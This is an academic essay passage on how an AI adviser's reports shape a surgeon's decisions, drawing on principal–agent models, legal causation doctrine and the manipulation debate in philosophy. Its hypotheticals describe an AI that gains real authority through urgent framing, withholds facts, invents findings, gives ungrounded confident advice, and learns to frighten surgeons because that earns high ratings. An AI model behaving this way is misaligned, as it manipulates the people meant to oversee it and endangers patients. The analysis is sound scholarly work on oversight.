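Even a surgeon who has a view may have formed it only after the influence began. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that AI suggestions can affect the opinions people express even in work where they keep final approval, so her later account of what she had been inclined to do is unreliable. She could write down a provisional decision before opening the report. That would work for the first report, but after a year of reading urgent ones she might lean towards surgery before opening the next. Her notes would then show that she already agreed with the report, even though earlier reports had produced her inclination. Grabisch and Rusinowska left such repeated influence for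 later work. Their *Determining models of influence* (2016) models players who keep revising their opinions in the light of everyone else's, but a hospital would still have to choose the moment at which a surgeon's opinion counts as her own.

Treating the earliest opinion as the authoritative one also has a deeper problem. Suppose the surgeon leans against operating, the AI points out a tumour she had missed, and she changes her mind. The index counts this as a defeat for her, although she would probably say the AI had helped her do what she wanted all along, which was to treat the patient well. To account for this, we need to know what she was trying to achieve and how much she knew.

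### Who knows enough to decide

The economic model in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it, and top executives often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny.

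In the model, a principal hires a subordinate to look for a project among at least three candidates, which look identical until someone investigates. Each project would bring the principal a profit and the subordinate a private benefit, such as easier work or better career prospects, though either could be negative. Doing nothing brings both zero. At least one candidate is so bad for the principal, and at least one so bad for the subordinate, that neither would choose blindly. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the effort reduces their payoff.

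The principal keeps formal authority, so she can always overrule the subordinate. What happens depends on who has learned something:

- If the principal is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever the subordinate proposes.
- If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes the project that is best for him, and she approves it unexamined.
- If neither is informed, they do nothing.

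If a principal is informed with probability 0.2 and her subordinate with probability 0.9, the principal makes the choice 20% of the time. The subordinate effectively makes it (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% of the time, and in the remaining 8% there is no project. She has the same right to overrule him in every case, but in the 72% where he effectively decides, she lacks the knowledge to use it.

### Why she may be right to approve

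Approving an unexamined proposal sounds careless, but in this model it is the best thing an uninformed principal can do. Let B be her profit from her own favourite project, and let αB be her average profit from the subordinate's favourite. The number α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, measures how well his interests match hers. Before we subtract the cost of her own investigations, she can expect

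EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If B = 1 and α = 0.9, this comes to 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.848. If she refused everything she had not checked, she would get only 0.2. Even with α = 0.1 she would get 0.272, so she should still approve.

The conclusion depends on α being positive. If the subordinate's favourite project reduced her payoff by 0.5 on average, approving it unexamined would leave her with 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16. She would do better to refuse, and he would lose his real authority. Aghion and Tirole also mention a middle case in which one of the plausible projects would harm her. If the subordinate can prove facts about the projects, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful one, so her formal authority has some force even when she knows nothing herself.

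The principal also has less reason to check a subordinate whose interests are congruent with hers. The benefit to her of a small increase in E is proportional to (1 − αe)B. With e = 0.9, that is 0.19B when α is 0.9 and 0.91B when α is 0.1, almost five times as much. A principal who trusts her subordinate therefore knows less and hands over more real authority. The subordinate works harder when she interferes less, because his discoveries are more likely to affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole's central trade-off is between this initiative and the principal's loss of control.

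The right to overrule may then be worth little. If she gave the subordinate formal authority and nobody's effort changed, the result would differ only when both were informed, which happens 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. She would lose 0.1 on average in those cases, or 0.018 overall. But he would investigate more if she could not overrule him, which might more than make up for the loss.

### Overload and urgency

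A principal can lose real authority without deciding to give it up. If she supervises more people, she has less time for each, and E falls. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example, the subordinate's share of decisions rises from 72% to 81%, even if he works no harder. Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm should give its managers somewhat too much to supervise, because overloaded managers can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages their subordinates' initiative. A surgeon who reads dozens of AI reports a day would be similarly overloaded. This would leave the AI with most of the real authority, without the same benefit, since an AI does not need that encouragement.

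Aghion and Tirole model urgency as a product that will soon be obsolete. The principal can't check a proposal until it arrives, and she earns nothing from it while she checks. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she stops checking and approves. If α is high enough, she approves at once. In their model the deadline comes from the market, but an adviser may be able to create one. If the AI's report makes surgery look urgent, the surgeon could stop examining the scan sooner, and the AI would gain real authority through its choice of words.

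A subordinate may also prefer to keep the principal uninformed. Suppose he could tell her something that would make her investigation easier. If she learns enough to choose, he gets whatever her favourite project is worth to him. If she doesn't, he gets his own favourite with probability e. He therefore gains by telling her only if her favourite is worth more to him than e times his own. With e = 0.9, he would stay silent even if her favourite were worth 80% as much to him as his own.

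### When the subordinate is an AI

Recent work applies this distinction to AI systems. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. The uninformed principal fails the first of these requirements in 72% of cases, even if her approval is rational.

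Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a principal who can let either a human or an AI decide. The AI's choice may match her interests better, but she may also need the human to put effort into learning about the options. In that case she is more likely to give the human the authority, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased. A highly reliable AI can weaken the human's reason to stay informed, which makes the human a poorer check on it.

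Two assumptions of the original model look doubtful for AI advisers. The first is that an uninformed subordinate says so, because he would suffer if the principal adopted a bad project. An AI system may make a confident recommendation whether or not it has good grounds for one. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that users may defer to an AI because of superior abilities it only seems to have. The AI would then have informal authority without the knowledge that justified the subordinate's. The second assumption is that the principal knows α. If α is negative but a surgeon believes that the AI's aims match hers, she will approve its proposals for what seem to be good reasons and be worse off each time.

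### Two different losses of power

The theories can disagree because the Hoede–Bakker index measures whose inclination prevails, while real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model depends on who holds the information. Their uninformed principal is the decider, but all the projects look the same to her, so she has no inclination for the subordinate to override and the index has nothing to measure. The model can still describe her position, because that requires only what the projects are worth to her and who has that information.

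Framing is the reverse case. An informed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model always picks the project that is best for her, however the options are worded. The surgeon's plain and framed reports contained the same findings, so if she had read and understood them, she would have full real authority under the model after either report. The Hoede–Bakker index would still reflect the effect of the wording, since her inclination prevails less often when she follows the framed report. An analyst who used only the economic model would therefore miss the kind of influence that worries people most about persuasive AI, but relying on the index alone could lead them to mistake useful information for domination.

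The theories also require different records. To estimate the Hoede–Bakker index, a hospital would need a record of what the surgeon had provisionally decided before she read the advice. To estimate real authority, it would need to know whether she had examined the scan well enough to judge the proposal. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a principal overrules a subordinate, but they warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. An AI trained to avoid rejection could behave the same way. The surgeon would then rarely overrule it, either because she approved everything unread or because her judgement had already determined what it proposed.

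## Whether a free choice by one person ends another's responsibility for the result

A surgeon who approves an AI's proposals without reading them has little real authority, but she still makes the final decision. The AI's developer could argue that she alone is responsible for the operation because she was free to refuse. In legal terms, the developer would be claiming that her approval was a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, which comes between one person's conduct and a harm and ends that person's responsibility for the harm.

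### Hart and Honoré on intervening choices

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the idea its best-known defence in their book *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. They asked how people choose "the" cause of an event from the many things it depended on. A fire needs oxygen, but we say that a short-circuit or a dropped cigarette caused it. As Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, they found that people choose on two principles, picking out departures from the normal course of events and free, deliberate human acts.

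People also tend to stop at a free act when they trace the causes of an event. If one person drops a cigarette and another deliberately fans the smouldering carpet, we say the second person caused the fire. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of responsibility, provided that the second intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. The rule applies even if the second act was likely, so the surgeon's 0.8 probability of operating after a framed report would not be enough to make the report the cause.

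Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, quotes an explanation that starts from the basic case of responsibility, which we describe with a plain verb, as in "He broke it". On this account, we treat harm at a distance as an extension of the basic case if only normal conditions come between the act and the harm. The comparison no longer holds when the harm also required another person's intervention.

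Advice does not fit this rule well. The surgeon does what the AI's report gave her reason to do, rather than exploiting a situation the AI happened to create. Hart and Honoré treated such cases separately, as "interpersonal transactions". For them, giving someone a reason to act is a causal relation of its own kind, different from the way a short-circuit causes a fire. A persuader can play a part in an act without "causing" it in their main sense. For example, Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, notes that Hart and Honoré denied that giving someone a reason to kill himself, without compulsion, amounts to causing his death.

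Criminal courts can still convict many persuaders as accomplices. In Gardner's encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law*, someone who pays another person to kill an enemy is an accomplice and the killer is the principal, even if the accomplice is the boss. Lorini and Sartor (2015) argue in *Influence and Responsibility* that the core of an accomplice's responsibility is having caused another agent's violation. But a person can be an accomplice only to someone else's wrong. If an adviser tricks an honest surgeon into a needless operation, the surgeon may have committed no crime.

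### When the adviser misleads the decider

The doctrine of innocent agency applies when someone commits a crime through a person who is not responsible for it, such as a small child or an adult who does not know the facts. The law treats the first person as if they had done the act themselves. In *Michael*, an old English case, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse never used it, but another child in the household fed it to the baby, and the court convicted the mother of murder.

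The harder question is how much a person must know for a choice to be informed. In *Field* (2021), a man who stood to inherit from his victim secretly drugged him for months to make him doubt his sanity. He then encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky, which killed him in combination with a sedative. The victim knew he was drinking whisky, but the trial judge told the jury that his decision was informed only if he knew the other man meant the drink to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, comparing the victim to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

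Du Bois-Pedain objects to the comparison. The swimmer misjudges the danger, since nobody is going to rescue him, but the whisky is equally strong whatever the person pouring it intends. The victim would probably have refused a drink from someone who wanted him dead, but that does not show that he misunderstood what he was drinking.

If an AI invented the findings in its report, the surgeon would be as poorly informed as the nurse in *Michael*. The framed report is a harder case, because its findings are true and she may be ignorant only of why the AI chose its words. Unlike the purpose behind the whisky, that reason seems relevant, because the word "urgent" is much weaker evidence of danger if the AI uses it to bring about more operations. A surgeon who trusted the word would then be more like the swimmer, who relied on a safeguard that did not exist.

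### The argument for clearing the adviser

Suppose instead that the surgeon knows everything relevant, including how the AI chooses its words. The argument that the report did not cause the operation has three premises:

1. Nobody can cause another person's free act.
2. The surgeon operated freely.
3. The report could cause the operation only by causing her to operate.

The third premise is true of the operation, but it would be false of the patient's recovery, which the AI could also affect through the aftercare plan. Even if the argument succeeded, it would not clear everyone connected with the AI. Gardner notes that the law sometimes holds people responsible for what their employees, animals or machines cause, even if they did not contribute to it themselves.

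The claim that nobody can cause a free act is much more doubtful, because the wording of the report affected how often the surgeon operated, even if she could have refused every time.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg attacked the claim in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an early response to Hart and Honoré. In one of his examples, which du Bois-Pedain retells, the suicidal Mr Blue knows that Mr Firmview firmly intends to shoot anyone who says a certain thing to him. Mr Blue says it, and Mr Firmview shoots him. Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in causing a voluntary act like this. He proposed that the more expectable a person's behaviour is, whether voluntary or not, the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

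Feinberg also compared influence to pulling a trigger. If the slightest touch makes someone act, most of the explanation lies in that person's own character, but if it takes a great deal to move them, the act belongs partly to whoever influenced them. In the surgeon's equation, C = 1 if U ≤ 0.3 + 0.5R, a higher U means she is harder to persuade. When U is 0.35, a slightly more urgent report would have been enough. When U is 0.75, it took nearly the full force of the framed report. The wording made the difference on both days, but by Feinberg's comparison the AI is more strongly connected with the operation on the day when U is 0.75.

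These two ideas can conflict, because some people, such as Mr Firmview, are both set off by the slightest prompting and very predictable. Du Bois-Pedain resolves the conflict by looking at what the influencer knew, and argues that someone who deliberately exploits another person's weakness cannot use that weakness as an excuse.

Some philosophers hold that free acts have no causes. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, replies that this view makes it hard to understand even asking for directions. People who think that nothing determines a free act in advance can still accept that it has causes. If someone poisons a man's food and a bystander has the antidote, it may be up to the bystander whether the poisoning becomes a cause of death. Similarly, it can be up to the surgeon whether the report becomes a cause of an operation.

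### Influence that leaves other choices open

A formal definition of influence makes this compatibility precise. Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Lorini and Sartor, set it out in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*. They use a logic of "seeing to it that", in which an agent sees to an outcome if the agent's choice guarantees it, whatever anyone else does. One agent influences another to do something if:

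- the influencer's action guarantees that the other will do it if rational,
- this was not going to be the case anyway, and
- the influencer knows both of these things.

Every rational choice open to the other person therefore leads to the act, but an irrational choice may still avoid it. Which choices are rational depends on the person's attitude to risk. An optimist compares the options by their best plausible outcomes, and a pessimist compares them by their worst.

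Suppose the surgeon can operate, wait or refer the patient to a colleague, and the hospital offers a bonus that makes operating clearly the best option for her. If she is rational, she will operate. The hospital has influenced her, although she could still wait or refer the patient.

Bonnet and colleagues focus mainly on influence that works by changing beliefs. In their example, John has back pain, and a bot on a medical website tells him that a drug will cure it without causing addiction. The bot knows that the drug is addictive, though they use words like "knows" about programs only as shorthand. John takes the drug. His wife Ann then learns of the danger and removes the pills. The bot has influenced John by persuasion, while Ann has influenced him by "regimentation", which means changing the options available to him.

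Both count as influence under the definition, but only the bot left John a choice, since he cannot take the pills once they are gone. Bonnet and colleagues mention that they could strengthen the definition by requiring that the act not be inevitable for the person who does it. This would exclude Ann's action but not the bot's, because John could have left the drug alone.

Changing a person's beliefs, unlike changing their options or rewards, can leave them wrong about what they stand to gain. The bonus makes operating worth more to the surgeon, so she is right about what she stands to gain. John chose rationally given what he believed, but the choice was bad for him because the bot had changed only his beliefs, not the drug. If the drug had been safe and the bot had truthfully told him so, it would have influenced him in the same sense. Bonnet and colleagues therefore need a separate definition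 for deception, which is persuading someone of something the persuader believes to be false. Whether the bot told the truth is crucial under Hart and Honoré's rule, because John's choice was informed only if it did.

The definition is too strict for many real cases. A framed report that leads to surgery 80% of the time does not guarantee surgery, so the AI would not count as influencing the surgeon unless all her refusals were irrational. Most advisers whose responsibility is in dispute influence decisions in this weaker, probabilistic way.

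### Williams's defence and its troubles in court

In "Finis for Novus Actus?" (1989), the legal scholar Glanville Williams defended the rule about intervening acts. He accepted that free acts have causes, that we can study those causes, and that judges may consider them when passing sentence. But what he called the autonomy doctrine concerns responsibility. Under it, a later person who acts with a sound mind, full knowledge and no pressure from the defendant replaces the defendant as the person responsible. Accomplices remain liable under the special rules on complicity, not because they caused the crime.

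Feinberg's examples do not refute this version, since a rule about responsibility need not hold everyone who helped cause a result responsible for it. But the rule needs its own justification. The House of Lords offered one in *Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a man had prepared a syringe of heroin for another resident of his hostel, who injected himself and died. The judges overturned the man's manslaughter conviction, holding that the law should treat informed adults of sound mind as autonomous beings who make their own decisions.

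Du Bois-Pedain finds it strange to present an addict reaching for a drug as a model of free choice. The courts have also failed to apply the rule consistently. In *Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a Jehovah's Witness, who refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons and died. Her refusal was considered, but the court still held him responsible for her death. In *Pagett* (1983), the police shot a hostage whom a gunman was using as a shield. The court held the gunman responsible too, although the police had acted voluntarily enough to be liable for negligence. Williams explained that the gunman had put the police under pressure. Du Bois-Pedain answers that in such cases the first person's conduct always prompts the second's to some extent, so we still need to know when this matters.

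*Wallace* (2018) is harder still. A woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept, leaving him severely disabled and in constant pain. He eventually asked doctors in Belgium to end his life. They confirmed that he was of sound mind and had considered his request carefully, then gave him a lethal injection. The trial judge ruled that the woman had no case to answer for murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and said the jury should decide whether it was reasonably foreseeable that he would commit suicide because of his injuries. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

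The man's request seems free, deliberate and informed, so Hart and Honoré's rule suggests that his attacker was not responsible for his death. Du Bois-Pedain uses Feinberg's approach to reach the opposite conclusion. The man had tried to stay alive until doctors ruled out any improvement. Only extreme suffering changed his mind, and his attacker had inflicted it deliberately.

On this approach, courts should weigh how strong the influence was, how predictable the response was, and whether the influencer intended the result. Intention matters because a person who intends a crime already has every reason not to act, even if the plan is unlikely to succeed. But a man who recommends a cruise to his rich uncle, hoping the ship will sink, is not really carrying out a plan to kill him.

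This fits the decided cases better than Williams's rule does, though du Bois-Pedain admits that it casts doubt on *Blaue*. It also makes verdicts less predictable. Du Bois-Pedain describes the factors as themes for a court to consider and thinks it futile to turn them into strict rules, so they would give little help to a developer who wanted to know in advance whether it would be responsible for an AI's advice.

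### Blomberg's case for full responsibility

Blomberg argues that a person can be fully to blame for someone else's free act even after telling only the truth. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and knows that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved. Omar thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, knowing that Mouzone will die as a result with a probability of 0.8. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 probability of success.

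Blomberg knows of no legal system that would hold Stringer liable for the killing in the first version. He argues that Stringer is nevertheless just as blameworthy for it as in the second:

1. Stringer directly controls only his own decisions and movements. He moves his lips in one version and his finger in the other.
2. He is responsible for these movements, since he makes them freely and understands what he is doing and its moral significance.
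3. Responsibility for a movement extends to a result if the movement caused the result in roughly the way the person intended and foresaw.
4. Mouzone's death meets this condition in both versions.

The third step is hard to reject. Once Stringer has pulled the trigger, he has no direct control over the bullet either. If people were responsible only for what they directly control, he would not be responsible for Mouzone's death even when he fired the shot himself.

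The best reply is that a person is a less reliable means of killing than a bullet. The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that someone is responsible for a result only if their behaviour is its "causal source". Roughly, this is the earlier event that would have brought about the result most robustly, meaning across the widest range of circumstances. Omar's own intention to kill is a more robust cause of the death than anything Stringer told him, because Omar might have changed his mind if he had learned something new or seen a police car outside Mouzone's house.

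Blomberg answers that responsibility depends on foresight rather than robustness. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele. A supremely intelligent being called Diana creates a zygote, knowing that thirty years later the person who grows from it will decide to do exactly what she wants. Slightly different circumstances would have ruined her plan, but she knew they would not arise. If the person kills someone as she intended, it seems right to hold Diana responsible.

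The example shows that a person with perfect foresight does not need a robust connection. Real advisers lack such foresight, and the more fragile the connection, the more reason we have to doubt that they foresaw the result. The reply therefore limits the cases Blomberg's argument applies to, but it does not show that Stringer is innocent.

The argument applies more easily to people who use AI than to AI itself. Blomberg's conditions for responsibility include the ability to feel and understand moral emotions such as guilt, which an AI may not have. He offers these as sufficient conditions, so an AI without that ability might still be responsible on some other basis. If a company trained an AI to word its reports in a way that led surgeons to perform needless operations, and intended this result, the company would be in much the same position as Stringer. If it had only been careless, it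 could still be to blame on Blomberg's view, but less so.

Blomberg accepts that the autonomy doctrine may be good legal policy, because courts have trouble finding out afterwards what someone like Stringer could have foreseen. This is less of a problem with AI, because a developer can test the same wording on many surgeons before releasing a system, and the results would be evidence of what the developer could have foreseen.

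### Responsibility is not a fixed sum

Blomberg rejects the "pie-model" of blame, which implies that if Omar is fully to blame for the killing, no blame is left for Stringer. How much each of them is to blame depends on his own intentions and knowledge. If Stringer had lied about who killed Omar's beloved, Omar might be less blameworthy, but this would not in itself increase Stringer's blame for the killing.

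Some courts hold two people fully responsible for one result. German law has a doctrine of "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". If a man tells a would-be killer that a passer-by is his intended victim, knowing that this is false, and the killer shoots the passer-by, a German court can convict both men as perpetrators of the same murder. English courts can also hold an attacker responsible for a death even if a doctor's negligent treatment was its immediate cause, and the doctor may be criminally liable too.

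The causal measures also allow this, since the surgeon's full effect on the operation did not reduce the AI's effect. Shapley shares do add up to a fixed total, but only because they are defined that way.

Unlike blame, compensation is a sum of money that can be divided. If a court awards a patient £100,000, every pound the developer pays reduces the hospital's share by a pound. But an equal split would not mean that each was only half to blame. The developer cannot reduce its own blame simply by proving that the surgeon should have refused to operate. To reduce hers, the surgeon would have to show that the developer's steering affected what she knew or how freely she could decide, not only that the developer meant to steer her.

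## Manipulation and persuasion: when an influenced person keeps control of the choice

A surgeon who claims that an AI's steering made her decision less free has to explain how it reduced her control. Showing that the report led her to operate isn't enough, because a true report about a tumour could do the same, and most people would say it left her fully in control. Philosophers have looked for the difference mainly by debating the manipulation argument, a puzzle about free will. The debate is about moral responsibility, but the replies to the argument include rival theories of how someone can lose control of a choice while still making it.

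### The manipulation argument

The argument attacks compatibilism, the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think responsibility depends on conditions that a determined person can meet, such as acting on desires one endorses and being able to respond to reasons. The philosopher Derk Pereboom describes four cases in which a Professor Plum meets these conditions and kills a Ms White for selfish reasons:

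1. Neuroscientists interfere with Plum's brain just before he deliberates, which makes him reason more selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly.
4. Plum is an ordinary, rather selfish person in a deterministic world.

Demetriou (2010), in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, describes the first stage of the argument as an attempt to show that someone can meet the best-known compatibilist conditions without being free. The whole argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

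- Plum is not responsible in the first case.
- Nothing that matters to responsibility changes between one case and the next.
- Therefore Plum is not responsible in the fourth case, and if determinism is true, neither is anyone else.

Alfred Mele's version needs only one step. Blomberg used Mele's story of Diana and the zygote to argue about Diana's responsibility, but Mele uses it to argue about the man who grows from the zygote, normally and without further interference. Suppose this man is not responsible for the act Diana planned. If he differs in no relevant way from a man in a deterministic world whose zygote formed in the usual way, then the second man is not responsible either.

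De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, calls the second premise the no-difference thesis. The thesis also matters for advice. If manipulation took away control simply by causing a choice, then nobody in a deterministic world would control anything, and it would make no difference to the surgeon's control whether an AI informed her or tricked her. To keep the distinction, we have to find something that only tricking her takes away.

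Some philosophers accept the no-difference thesis and conclude that Plum is responsible even in the first case. De Marco calls this a hard-line reply. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* supports a view of this kind, arguing that how a person acquires values is largely irrelevant to responsibility, although the manipulation itself wrongs the person. For the surgeon, this would mean looking only at how she decides now, not at what made her decide that way.

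Soft-line replies deny the no-difference thesis. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that a directly manipulated person isn't exercising intentional agency, because the manipulator's activity changes the kind of causal process that produces the behaviour. That may be right when scientists adjust Plum's brain while he thinks, but it is much less plausible when an AI writes a report and leaves the surgeon to think about it.

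### Three accounts of what manipulation takes away

According to bypassing views, the problem with manipulation is how the person acquired the attitudes behind the act. People can normally assess their values and endorse or change them. Brain surgery that implants a desire bypasses these capacities, whereas an argument can change a person's attitudes only through them.

Bypassing alone can't remove responsibility, because it probably happens to everyone all the time. De Marco retells Mele's example of Carl, who has promised himself that he will give up snacks for six months. Carl feels a few resistible urges every day and sometimes gives in. Suppose someone uses subliminal messages to give him one such urge a day, and he gives in to about 5% of them. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose naturally.

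Mele therefore proposes a much narrower test. A person is not directly responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

- For years, the person's values had ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
- The person was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, which the person neither agreed to nor was responsible for, suddenly and radically changed those values and made the act attractive.
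- As a result, the person either could not do otherwise, or could do so only because of values that the bypassing had produced.

On manipulator-focused views, the difference between Plum and most people lies outside Plum himself. On these views, we can't explain why he lacks responsibility without mentioning the neuroscientists, who used him to carry out their own plan. Most people's choices also have causes, but nobody is using those people to carry out a plan.

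John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer a third account, based on what they call guidance control. It requires the act to come from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and is the person's own, but it does not require that the person could have done otherwise. For the mechanism to respond to reasons, a person using it must recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern across a range of possible situations and, in at least one of them, act on a good reason to do otherwise. People make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves, on good evidence, as the source of what it leads them to do and as fair targets for praise and blame. Someone whose desires were implanted last night has had no chance to do this, which helps explain why De Marco lists Fischer and Ravizza among the bypassing theorists.

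### Four reports to the surgeon

To compare these accounts, suppose the AI can write four reports, each of which raises the probability of surgery from 0.3 to 0.8:

- **True.** The AI reports that the damage is spreading, and it is.
- **Selective.** Every statement is true, but the AI leaves out a later scan in which the damage has stopped spreading.
- **False.** The AI reports a spread that no scan shows.
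- **Fearful.** The findings are accurate and complete, but the report begins by reminding the surgeon of a patient who died last year after she decided to wait. That patient had a different condition.

The accounts give roughly these verdicts:

| Report | Bypassing | Manipulator-focused | Reasons-responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Keeps control | Keeps control, unless an honest plan counts | Keeps control |
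| Selective | Keeps control | Loses control if the omission was part of a plan | Keeps control |
| False | Keeps control | Loses control if the lie was part of a plan | Keeps control |
| Fearful | Probably keeps control | Loses control if the reminder was part of a plan | Depends on what would still change her mind |

The true report is the easy case, but it helps show that a person can control a choice without being able to choose otherwise. After reading it, the surgeon might say that she had no choice but to operate. Philosophers compare this kind of inability to Martin Luther's "Here I stand, I can do no other". On Daniel Dennett's account, a person in this position cannot do otherwise because they see the situation so clearly and their rational control is unimpaired. Under the last part of Mele's test, this inability counts against responsibility only if bypassing produced it. A report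 that always changed the surgeon's mind would therefore not necessarily weaken her control.

The true report is also a problem for manipulator-focused views. Suppose the AI aims to increase the number of operations and reports the spreading damage only because it expects the surgeon to respond by operating. If another agent's plan were enough to remove control, every honest persuader who hoped to succeed would take it away from the person they persuaded. Defenders of these views have to add that a plan removes control only if the planner uses the wrong means, and they need one of the other accounts, or something like it, to say which means are wrong.

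### Why lying seems to leave control intact

It is odd that two of the three accounts still count the surgeon as in control after the AI lies to her. She read the false report, weighed it and drew a reasonable conclusion. The lie did not bypass her judgement, and if the report had described healthy tissue, she would have responded to that instead. Fischer and Ravizza can still excuse her, because they treat knowledge as a separate condition for responsibility. The accounts concentrate on cases like Plum's, in which the agent knows what he is doing.

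This division makes sense for deciding whether to blame the surgeon, but it is incomplete as an account of what she controls. Given the false report, she still controls whether the operation takes place but, by Chin and colleagues' definition, not whether it goes to patients who need it.

The selective report does the same, and it is harder to catch because every statement in it is true. The surgeon would find the lie in the false report if she checked every statement, but to protect herself from the selective one, she would have to ask what else the AI knew. Her control therefore depends on whether she has the time and access to find out.

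### When fear does the work

The fearful report gives her no false beliefs about the patient. It comes closer to bypassing, since the memory may frighten her before she can consider whether it is relevant. But it clearly passes Mele's test. She already operated after 30% of plain reports, so her values never ruled out wanting to operate, and she can still consider whether last year's death is relevant to this patient.

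Her position resembles Carl's, except that the fearful report overturns about 71% of her refusals, compared with 5% of his. This suggests that the fear is hard to resist but doesn't prove it, because the true report changes her mind just as often.

Fischer and Ravizza's account suggests a better test, which is to see whether her choices still respond to differences between patients. Suppose a third of her patients need surgery and the rest do not. Here are two (invented) ways in which fearful reports could raise her overall rate from 30% to 80%:

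| | Patients who need surgery | Patients who do not | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fearful report, first surgeon | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Fearful report, second surgeon | 84% | 78% | 80% |

The total effect is 0.5 for both surgeons. The first still operates 30 percentage points more often on patients who need surgery than on those who don't. For the second, that gap has shrunk from 60 points to 6, so the patient's condition now makes almost no difference to whether she operates.

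Both surgeons could still have guidance control, because Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to act on a contrary reason in just one possible situation. This low threshold may be right for blame, but it would hide most of what the second surgeon has lost. The rates are also only evidence about her reasoning, because responsiveness depends on what she would do about the same patient if the reasons were different.

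All these accounts have more difficulty with slow influence. Mele's test covers only sudden changes that follow very recent bypassing. If a year of fearful reports gradually made the surgeon more willing to operate, the test would not excuse her, even though her values might change as much as Plum's did. She would also have had time to accept the new way of deciding as her own, but it is doubtful that she accepts it on good evidence if she has no idea how it came about.

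### A distortion that nobody intended

Suppose a developer trains the AI to write reports that surgeons rate as useful, and surgeons happen to give higher ratings to reports that frighten them. The AI learns to mention past deaths. The developer never wanted this, and people disagree about whether the AI has intentions, but the surgeon reads the same words she would if somebody had planned them.

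De Marco takes a similar case, Machine Induction, from Xiaofei Liu. A machine that nobody designed or controls sends out random radio signals, which shape Plum's character and thoughts until he decides to kill White. Many philosophers think such cases are a problem for manipulator-focused views, because if Plum seems no more responsible than he was with the neuroscientists, the presence of a manipulator can't be what matters. Liu replies that Plum is responsible in this case because he is no different in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

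De Marco answers that this depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly replaced values that had ruled out killing, Plum would meet every part of Mele's test, and he would not be responsible, whether or not anyone had planned the change. Ordinary people in a deterministic world don't undergo changes like that, so a compatibilist can excuse Plum without excusing everyone. If the signals only gave him an urge he could resist, he would be more like Carl.

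"I did not mean it" is therefore a defence for the developer, but it is no reason to think that the surgeon kept control of her choice. If we judge her control by her capacities, we reach the same verdict on both versions of the fearful report. Judging it by another agent's plan would make the verdict depend on whether the AI had intentions, even though neither she nor her patient would notice any difference.

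### What people see when someone planned the pressure

Ordinary people's judgements of blame do depend on whether the influence was planned. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 Americans about a government that destroyed farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raided a village, stole its food and killed innocent people. In one version, the government caused the shortage on purpose to provoke the attack, and in the other it did so by accident. Participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack, even though the workers knew nothing of the plan. The average blame rating was 4.35 with a plan and 5.32 without one, a medium-sized difference (0.62 standard deviations).

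A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. The workers received less blame for attacking the village the government had chosen than for attacking another one (3.89 against 4.27), a small effect of 0.22 standard deviations. The government's blame hardly changed, so the workers' lower rating does not seem to come from shifting blame onto the government.

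Phillips and Shaw think that people saw the government as controlling the workers. In a third study, 123 people also rated whether the government had made the workers attack or caused them to. These ratings accounted for about a third of the plan's effect on blame. In two further studies, with 189 and 405 people and four different stories, similar ratings again helped to explain the effect, but ratings of how badly the manipulator had behaved did not.

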